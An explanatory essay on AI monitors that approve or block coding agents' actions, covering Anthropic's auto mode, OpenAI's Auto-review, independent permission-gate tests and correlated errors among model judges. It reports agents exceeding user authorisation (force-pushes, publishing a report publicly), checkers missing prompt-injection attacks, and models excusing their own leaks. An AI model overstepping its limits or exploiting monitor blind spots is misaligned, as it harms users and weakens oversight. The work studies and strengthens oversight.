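Until recently this overseer was usually the user. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex stopped before a risky command and waited for permission. But an agent may ask dozens or hundreds of times a day, and people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. Both companies now offer an AI model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for its individual and team plans in August 2026.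 According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer releases start in auto mode on every plan.

### How auto mode decides

Most actions go ahead without review by a language model. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change the computer's state, such as reading or searching files, and specific commands that the user has chosen to always allow. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can review and undo them with version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a checker, a language model that Anthropic first built on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

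On the first pass, the checker is instructed to lean towards blocking and answers yes or no without writing out any reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the same model receives the same information again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action runs. Reasoning takes time and money, so Anthropic uses it only for flagged actions.

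The checker's instructions cover both skill and context. It must judge what a command would really do, whatever its wording, and treat a chain of commands as one action. It must also separate what the user authorised from what merely relates to the user's goal. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't authorise a fix. By default the checker trusts only the repository the agent is working in, but users can add servers and services they trust. Anthropic doesn't describe any step for estimating the task's value.

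Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work. It measured misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and on 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | False-positive rate | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

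The second pass can only release actions that the first pass flagged, so it can reduce false blocks but cannot reduce misses. It cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40 per 10,000, and let through five or six more of the 52 overeager actions. This was a better tradeoff than raising the first pass's cutoff. If the scores were normally distributed, adding the second pass raised *d′* from about 2.9 to 3.6, whereas a first-pass cutoff high enough to block only 0.4% of harmless actions would have missed about 41% of the overeager ones.

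The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. A checker might also find those harder to catch.

Most blocks may still be wrong, because overeager actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, the two passes together would block about 48 of every 10,000 actions, 8 of them correctly. The first pass alone would block about 860, 9 of them correctly.

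### What the checker reads

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent, not danger. The checker had the skill but misread the context, reading too much into something the user had said. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. Approving one action also doesn't approve every similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost.

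Anthropic also compared different inputs. The experimental version that received only the agent's commands missed the fewest overeager actions, but without the user's messages it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Adding the agent's own messages and the results of its commands to the user's messages made performance on the overeager actions worse. Anthropic released the version that received only the user's messages and the agent's commands, which had the best balance.

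Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. It also wanted to prevent the agent from persuading the checker to approve an action, and to exclude instructions that an outsider might have planted in a web page or file. It published no figures for the comparison, and if the test used only the 52 overeager actions, small differences could easily be due to chance.

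Leaving out the results of commands removes information the checker may need. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123. The checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the user's jobs and found that number or guessed it.

Context can also disappear when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent's record has the first agent's instruction where the user's request would normally be, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the first agent delegates, while the checker can still compare it with the user's request.

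Giving the checker selected facts about the environment seems to have helped. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and then strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more of this information. The checker now receives the visibility of the repository, public or private, that a push would send code to, and the repository's current state before a command that could discard uncommitted work. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. On those, the checker caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

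An overseer with these facts could tell a harmless branch deletion from one that destroys a colleague's work. But Anthropic added new rules about confidential data at the same time, and it didn't report the false-positive rate from before or after. Part of the improvement may come from the rules or from a lower cutoff.

### People who approved dangerous commands

The natural baseline for auto mode is the person it replaces. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

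Inattention explains some of the testers' failures. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and people don't forget what a command does over a session. But 17% is already very low, so growing fatigue can explain only a small part of the result. Many testers may have arrived with a habit of clicking through prompts, which would also be a failure of attention.

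The stakes were also low for the testers. The code wasn't theirs, and a ruined test environment would have done them little harm, while a refusal might have delayed their task. *H* is close to zero for such a tester, so approving nearly everything is sensible. A developer with a live database has far more to lose. Real users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests they pay attention when a decision seems worth it, although people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different one, which doesn't require recognizing danger.

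Some testers may not have understood the command. Anthropic reports no test of this, but one could ask the same people afterwards, with no task to finish, which commands were dangerous. If most of them could identify the dangerous ones, it would mean that they had the skill but had not been paying attention.

Because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, the study also provides little evidence about cases that depend on whether the user consented. It gives no false-positive rate for the testers or for auto mode, and an overseer that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 planted commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so adding the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

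Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

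### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted area where an agent can edit the project's files but can't use the network. Only actions outside the sandbox need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Codex agent that approves or denies these actions. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7.

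The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, but its false-positive rate isn't necessarily 0.9%. The sample consisted of actions that users had approved, and users approve almost everything, so some of those actions may have been harmful. Suppose 1,000 approved actions include 5 harmful ones, and the reviewer denies 9. If those 9 include all 5 harmful actions, the reviewer has missed nothing and its false-positive rate is 4 out of 995, or 0.4%. If all 9 are harmless, it has missed every harmful action and its false-positive rate is 0.9%. The approval rate is 99.1% in both cases, and it would be 100% for a reviewer that approved everything, including the harmful actions.

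Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on artificial cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of those in which an agent went too far by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. This is higher than auto mode's 83%, but that figure comes from real actions. Auto mode caught about 94% of the artificial cases in its own tests. Trębacz and colleagues also found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and working out what the user intended, though they give no figures. They released Auto-review with GPT-5.4, set to a low level of reasoning.

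Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against a different threat, hostile instructions planted in material that the agents would read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference came from the agents themselves. With no overseer, 19% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol and an average of 0.09% against the Claude models. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

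### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of auto mode and got far worse results than Anthropic had. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of chore: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The requests differed in how directly they stated the task, how many objects they might cover, and whether the system was low-impact or high-impact. Each request came with an answer key listing the objects the agent was allowed to change.

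The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a language model compared each with the answer key. A person who rechecked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones, or 20%. Anthropic's figures for these two rates were 17% and 0.4%.

Part of the gap comes from the fixed rules. Auto mode allows edits to project files without a check. Ninety-three of the actions were such edits, and in this test some of the files held the state of the systems the agent was managing. The checker also did badly on the 160 actions it judged, blocking 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, a *d′* of about zero.

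The choice of cases probably explains most of the remaining difference. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden objects side by side, often with similar names. Few of Anthropic's 10,000 ordinary actions were likely to be so close to the limits of what the user had allowed. People or software had already identified its 52 overeager actions as wrong. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of rates directly.

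The checker was more cautious on the high-impact systems, as an overseer should be when *H* is higher. False positives rose from 9% to 35%, but misses fell only from 88% to 75%. Lowering the cutoff helps little if the overseer can't tell the two kinds of action apart. Overall, agents completed 33% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 30% with no checks.

### Stating what the user allowed

Later work on the same 128 requests explains why the checker couldn't tell them apart. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and on a similar agent, Qwen Code. The three checkers missed between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed. For 132 of those 143 actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's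 request nor in anything the agent had looked up. For example, one user told the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but didn't specify whose files. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own.

The checkers faced much the same problem as a classifier that receives identical virology questions from a vaccine researcher and an attacker. A stricter checker could have blocked every action that the user had authorised only vaguely, but it would also have blocked the permitted actions, because the requests behind them were just as vague.

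Yang and colleagues then added one statement to each request, such as a rule that the agent may delete only files that belong to Alex, a named project and the development system. They had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, with the rule | False positives, original request | False positives, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
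| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's *d′* rose from about zero to about 3.4, although the same model was judging the same actions. Its miss rates come from only 24 actions, and its decisions were unstable. In three rounds with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Still, both kinds of error fell for all three checkers. The main weakness of the experiment is that the rules came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas users would often write partial or mistaken ones.

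When Yang and colleagues tested nine models with a single checking procedure, facts about the objects reduced misses only after the models had the rule. Without the rule, showing the models the results of the agent's commands and who owned the objects left the average miss rate at about 60%, though false positives fell from 25% to 16%. With the rule alone, the miss rate was 9%. Adding the results of commands lowered it to 2%, and adding the objects' current details lowered it to 1%.

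A checker needs both when an agent cancels a job by its number, because the rule that the agent can cancel only Alex's jobs doesn't tell the checker whose job abc123 is. In these cases, the models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they had only the rule and 4% when they also had the results of earlier commands. This counts against Anthropic's view that a checker rarely needs those results. Anthropic's later practice of supplying the state of the repository suggests a compromise in which the software looks up a few relevant facts for the checker and leaves out the rest of the output.

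Codex's remaining misses had another cause. Its reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and, separately, how much harm the action could do. In one round with the rules added, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of 84 forbidden actions. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because they were reversible or limited in scope. These misses differ from those Anthropic studied, in which the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Approving a less harmful action without consent can be reasonable, since a lower *H* raises the blocking threshold, but a user who set an explicit rule may not want the overseer to weigh it against anything.

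Adding a sentence stating the rule to the request also prevented harm that the checkers had mostly missed. When the agents repeated the tasks with this sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

### Stronger and weaker monitors

A stronger model didn't make up for a missing rule. Yang and colleagues sent each product's original requests to a more capable model from the same developer. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second pass and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the same change raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

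This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that stronger models are better at judging both risk and intent. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's artificial cases contained enough information to judge both. A more capable model can make better use of what the user wrote, but it can't recover a rule the user left out.

Models still differed with the rule. In the common procedure, GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker of the two OpenAI models tried in Codex, blocked 38% of authorised actions with the rule and 37% without it. In Codex's own checker, the same model blocked 3% with the rule. A monitor's instructions and inputs can therefore affect overblocking as much as the choice of model.

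The size a monitor needs to be also depends on what it looks for. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools that Meta uses to guard its agents. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier, with 86 million parameters, that looks for text meant to hijack a model. AlignmentCheck uses a far larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, to judge whether an agent is still pursuing the user's goal. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, PromptGuard 2 detected 97.5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and AlignmentCheck detected 83% at a false-positive rate of 2.5%. These rates imply a *d′* of about 4.3 for the small model and 2.9 for the large one.

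The two tools have different jobs, so comparing them isn't a fair test of model size. The comparison does suggest that a very small model can recognise hostile wording, while deciding whether an action serves the user's purpose remains hard for a large one. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* examines the agent's full reasoning, which auto mode deliberately leaves out.

### Policies written for a single task

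Users rarely write out everything an agent may and may not do. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) have a language model write the rules at the start of each task. The model receives the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names. It lists the commands the agent may use, with limits and a reason for each, and an ordinary program enforces the list.

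In one example, Alice asks the agent to reply to urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting emails because this task doesn't require it. The model writes the policy without access to any email's contents, so an attacker's email can't change the rules.

Tsai and Bagdasarian compared this system with simpler ones on 20 office tasks, averaging over five trials.

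| Policy | Tasks completed (of 20) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Allow everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Written for each task | 12.0 |
| Forbid every change | 0 |

The strictest policy prevented all harm but also all useful work, because every task required the agent to change something. The task-specific policies allowed about as much work as the permissive one and were better at stopping inappropriate actions. The researchers planted an email asking for all messages about urgent security problems to be forwarded to another employee. With no policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. The task-specific policies allowed forwarding only when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. However, a single planted email is weak evidence, and the experiment used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model.

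A task-specific policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants. If the user doesn't say whose files to delete, the model writing the policy has to guess, as the checkers in Yang and colleagues' test did. The model also can't anticipate actions that depend on something the agent hasn't read yet, as when the user asks it to do whatever the manager's email says. But developers can have the user approve the policy before work begins. People may read one short list of rules more carefully than the fiftieth permission prompt, as the high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests, though Tsai and Bagdasarian didn't test this. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google now uses the design in its platform for business agents.

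### Blocks that come with a reason

False blocks add up over a long task here too. At auto mode's rate of 0.4%, an agent that submits 100 harmless actions has a one-in-three chance of having at least one blocked. To keep the session going, auto mode gives the agent a reason for each refusal and tells it to find a safer way without trying to bypass the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

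How far this lowers *V* depends on how often the agent recovers. Suppose a block delays the work by an hour if the agent has to wait for the user and by a minute if it finds another way. In OpenAI's illustration, Codex continues safely after four of its seven denials. At that rate the average delay is 4/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 60, or about 26 minutes. If the agent recovered 19 times out of 20, the average would be about 4 minutes. An overseer can be more cautious when the agent recovers more often. With an *H* of 1,000 minutes, the blocking threshold falls from 5.7% with no recovery to 2.6% at OpenAI's rate and 0.4% at the higher one.

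Giving a reason for an objection also reduces the skill the overseer needs. A safety editor has to find a good replacement action itself, whereas a checker that explains its objection leaves this to the agent, which usually knows more about the task. If the checker objects that a deletion might destroy unmerged work, the agent can check which branches have been merged and delete only those.

This works only when the agent can find another way to do the task. Tsai and Bagdasarian's system also returned a reason with each refusal, but its policies sometimes blocked steps that weren't strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and their simple agent then made no progress. The alternative can also be more dangerous than the original action. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing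 site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. A mistaken block could have the same effect as the failed upload, so the overseer has to judge the second attempt as carefully as the first.

The number of refusals doesn't show how many were justified. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one refusal, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the checker is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But a false-positive rate of 0.4% would by itself produce a refusal in about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions.

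When alarms go to a person instead of back to the agent, false ones use up that person's time. Yan and colleagues built a system that ranks alarms so that reviewers see the likeliest false ones first. When reviewers could inspect only 5% of the alarms, the system found a third more false alarms than the best earlier method tested. It learns from runs that people have verified as safe, all of which the monitor had passed. False alarms are safe runs that the monitor stopped, so the system has to correct for that difference to avoid repeating the monitor's mistakes.

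## What an overseer loses in independence by learning the task

Most of the overseers described so far did better when they knew more about the task. The most convenient source of that knowledge is often the agent itself, or someone very like it. An overseer is independent to the degree that its errors, information and interests are separate from those of the agent it oversees. It can lose that independence in at least three ways while learning the task.

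An overseer can use the agent's own estimates, as SEditor's editor does with the proposer's critic. If that critic overrates a risky shortcut, the proposer will take the shortcut and the editor will be less likely to change it.

An overseer that learns the task can come to rely on the agent's account of events. KNOWS learns which object is the target from the robot's own attention. Anthropic kept the agent's messages away from auto mode's checker partly to stop the agent from persuading the checker to approve something. Even an honest agent that has misread a list of branches will repeat the mistake in its summary.

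An overseer can also lose independence by sharing the agent's training, profession or interests, as when the same OpenAI model writes code and reviews it. This can happen without any communication between the two. They may overlook the same things because they learned from the same material, or they may want the same outcome, as when a moderator excuses a neighbour's threat.

The remedies differ too. Withholding the agent's messages from the overseer doesn't correct a blind spot that comes from shared training, and bringing in someone from another profession doesn't help much if that person sees only the agent's summary.

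### How often both fail together

Suppose the agent makes a harmful error with probability *a*, and the overseer would miss a harmful error with probability *m*. An error gets through only if both fail. Write ρ for the correlation between the two failures, which is 0 when they are unrelated. Then

P(both fail) = *am* + ρ√[*a*(1 − *a*)*m*(1 − *m*)].

This formula rearranges the definition of correlation. The covariance of two yes-or-no events is the probability that both happen minus *am*, and the square root is the product of their standard deviations.

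With *a* = 5%, *m* = 10% and no correlation, 0.5% of actions are uncaught errors. A correlation of 0.5 raises that to about 3.8%. An independent overseer with *m* = 30% does better despite its higher overall miss rate, letting through errors on 1.5% of actions. The two overseers let through the same share when the correlation is about 0.15.

The example also shows why a laboratory test can overstate how well an overseer catches errors. If testers plant harmful errors in randomly chosen actions, the correlated overseer misses 10% of them. But the agent's own errors aren't random. The agent makes errors in 5% of its actions, and the overseer misses errors in 3.8% of all actions, which is about three-quarters of the agent's errors.

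The comparison so far favours the independent overseer, who hasn't learned the task, but it leaves out false blocks. Suppose the knowledgeable overseer blocks 1% of harmless actions and the independent one blocks 20%. If 500 of 10,000 actions are harmful, the knowledgeable overseer would block 95 of the 9,500 harmless ones and the independent overseer would block 1,900.

| Overseer | Harmful actions missed | False blocks |
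|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable, correlation 0.5 | 377 | 95 |
| Less knowledgeable, independent | 150 | 1,900 |

The independent overseer prevents 227 more harms but makes 1,805 more false blocks, so it is the better choice only if a missed harm is at least eight times as bad as a false block. If only 50 of the 10,000 actions were harmful and each overseer missed the same share as before, a missed harm would have to be more than 80 times as bad. Independence is most valuable where errors are common or very damaging.

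### Grant reviewers who know the field

Research funders have faced this trade-off for decades. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, asks committees of working scientists to score grant applications. A specialist can judge better than an outsider whether an experiment will work, but may also want the money to go to their own field. Funding a weak project resembles missing a harm, and rejecting a good one resembles overblocking.

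In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2013) separated the benefit of reviewers' expertise from the harm from their bias in 93,558 applications. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so simply comparing applicants with and without close reviewers would confuse favouritism with quality.

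Li got around this by using the difference between permanent and temporary committee members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and do most of the initial assessments. Temporary members serve as needed and have less influence, but their scientific records are similar. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. She measured an application's quality by counting citations to papers the applicant published on the same topic soon after the review. This worked for rejected applications too, because scientists often apply with nearly finished research and publish it anyway.

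Having a permanent rather than a temporary member as the close reviewer raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 21.4%. Li attributes about 0.5 points to bias, as much as an applicant would gain from a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But decisions also followed quality over 50% more closely when an applicant had a close permanent reviewer. Closeness therefore seems to have both moved the cutoff in the applicant's favour and raised *d′*.

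Li estimated the net effect by working out which applications would have won if the committees had treated applicants with close permanent reviewers like other applicants. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded research would have produced 2–3% fewer publications and citations. The journal version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss in quality from excluding close reviewers at around 3%.

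The net gain is small, and it depends on citations being a fair measure of good research. NIH rules already excluded an applicant's coauthors, colleagues and advisers from the decision. Li's result therefore supports letting people review applicants in their own field, but not applicants they have close ties to.

Reviewers can also be harsher on work close to their own. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a US medical school and randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals. The team measured closeness by comparing each proposal's standard subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. On a 10-point scale, the closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant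 ones.

Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more of a proposal's flaws. Almost anyone can appreciate the promise of a new treatment, but it may take a specialist to see that the experiment won't work. Self-interest explains the data less well. Evaluators who marked down close proposals to hold back rivals should also have marked down conventional ones, which stay nearest to existing work, but the most novel proposals got the lowest scores. Evaluators close to the topic penalised novelty as much as distant ones did, so learning a field may not stop an overseer from overblocking unusual work.

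The experiment had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so it can't show whether the experts' lower scores were more accurate. Its results may differ from Li's because of anonymity. Her reviewers knew whose application they were reading and discussed it in committee, so loyalty could more easily affect their judgement. Hiding applicants' names may remove some favouritism while keeping much of the experts' critical judgement, though neither study tested that directly.

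### Whether stronger models share more mistakes

Many AI overseers learned from much the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models in another dataset, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

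Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA, which covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions just because both are right. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the most that could remain:

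CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (80 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. The full version also uses the probability each model gives every option, so a confident agreement counts for more than a narrow one.

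Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between two yes-or-no records of error, which neither measure gives. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this correlation for newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each model had to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. On 400 such pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For five small open-weight models, accuracy was 66% and the correlation was 0.20. Between a leading model and a small one, the correlation was about 0.07.

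These measured figures can replace the invented numbers in the earlier example. If a leading model makes a decision and a second model checks it, the published averages imply roughly the following.

| Second model | Errors caught if independent | Errors actually caught | Correct decisions disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 92% | 40% | 4% |
| Small open-weight model | 66% | 55% | 33% |

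The small model is better at detecting the leading model's errors, although it is wrong four times as often. But it disagrees with a third of the correct decisions, so an overseer built on it would overblock heavily. These models were judging responses, not approving an agent's actions, and the correlation between an agent and its overseer could be higher or lower than it was here.

As models improve and their errors become more correlated, a second opinion from a similar model adds less, but the combination can still become safer because joint failures can become rarer. By the same arithmetic, two leading models are both wrong on about 5% of the pairs, compared with about 16% for two small ones.

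The cause of the correlation between leading models remains unclear. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for the difficulty of each pair barely changed it. Further training on preferences did not explain it either, since that training slightly lowered the correlation among three smaller models.

Most of the evidence suggests that stronger models share more of their mistakes, but there are exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 tasks and found that the errors of the two best, Claude and Gemini, were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. A group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. These correlations compare the sizes of errors across a small number of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with Hossain and colleagues' figures.

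An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in a harder one. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted far fewer of these shared failures. Adding another similar model to the panel would probably not have helped with those questions.

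### Models that judge their own work

A judge can be lenient without any favouritism if it makes the same mistake as the model it is marking, because it will mark the wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the same company. The judges also underestimated stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. An overseer that is less competent at the task than the agent will overblock in the same way.

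Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version and Llama scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

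That control matters because a good model may prefer its own answers only because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that many earlier results confuse this preference with bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided the problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. They then looked only at the criteria that an answer had failed.

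GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to judge a failed test as passed in its own code as in code from unrelated models. The ratios for the other 11 judges ranged from 0.8 to 6, and most were above 1. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, but its mistakes were concentrated in its own code. The formula predicts roughly this pattern when the correlation is high. A model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code will probably misunderstand it again when it judges the code.

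Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't do much to reduce a model's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a model ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did, and concealing which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. A model can share another model's misconceptions without knowing which model wrote the answer.

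Judges aren't always more lenient towards models from their own family. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, checked whether judges reported fewer failures by such models and found no strong pattern.

A model can also lose independence just because of where an action appears in a conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes and emails. They sometimes presented the action in a new conversation, as something the user had supplied, and sometimes asked for the rating as a follow-up, after the model had taken the action itself.

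In the code test, the model rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time when it did the rating in a new conversation. This fell to 92% when it rated the patch as a follow-up, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. If the ratings were normally distributed, *d′* would be about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7. In another test, the models became five times as likely to approve a code change after following malicious instructions hidden in the repository. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself.

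Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, and letting it reason for longer didn't reliably reduce the bias. The bias was also weak or absent when a person or another model had produced the action, so a developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples could miss the problem. A simple remedy is to have the same model judge the action in a new conversation. This deals with the bias that comes from having just taken the action, but the model will still have whatever blind spots it had when it acted.

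### Keeping the knowledge and the independence

Li described the difficulty to the American Economic Association by saying that funders would like to tell experts that "we want all your information but we don't want your conflicts of interest". Several designs try to get the information without the conflicts.

Taking facts from the user or the environment has the strongest support. Yang and colleagues' checkers made far fewer errors of both kinds when they received the user's rule, and fewer still when they also received the results of commands, neither of which the agent had written. But the agent chooses which commands to run, so if it never looks up who owns a job, the owner won't appear in the results. Software that always looks up certain facts, as auto mode's does with a repository's visibility, gives the agent less control over what the overseer knows. Yang and colleagues tested agents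 doing ordinary chores, so their results don't show how well the design works against an agent trying to mislead the checker.

Sometimes an overseer can run a test instead of relying on an opinion, as with the reported flaw in OpenSSL. An overseer that ran Pombal and colleagues' tests would not have needed to ask GPT-5 about its own code.

Another design has an expert judge the facts and someone else decide whether the risk is acceptable. For the branch cleanup, an engineer could report which branches hold unmerged work, and the team's manager could decide whether to risk losing it. The engineer would supply *p*, the probability of harm, and the manager would supply *V* and *H*. An engineer who wanted the cleanup finished could still understate *p*, but would no longer set the threshold.

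Li's paper includes a mathematical model of how far such advice can be trusted. A reviewer learns something about an application's quality and recommends accepting or rejecting it. The committee wants to fund the application only if its expected quality is above *U*, the value of spending the money elsewhere. A reviewer with a bias of size *B* towards their own field recommends any application in that field with an expected quality above *U* − *B*. If *B* is small, the committee does best to follow the recommendation, because it is still informative. Above a certain level of bias, the recommendation is no longer informative enough to follow, and the committee rejects every application in the reviewer's field. An expert's bias towards approval can therefore cause overblocking, because the committee stops trusting the expert's recommendations.

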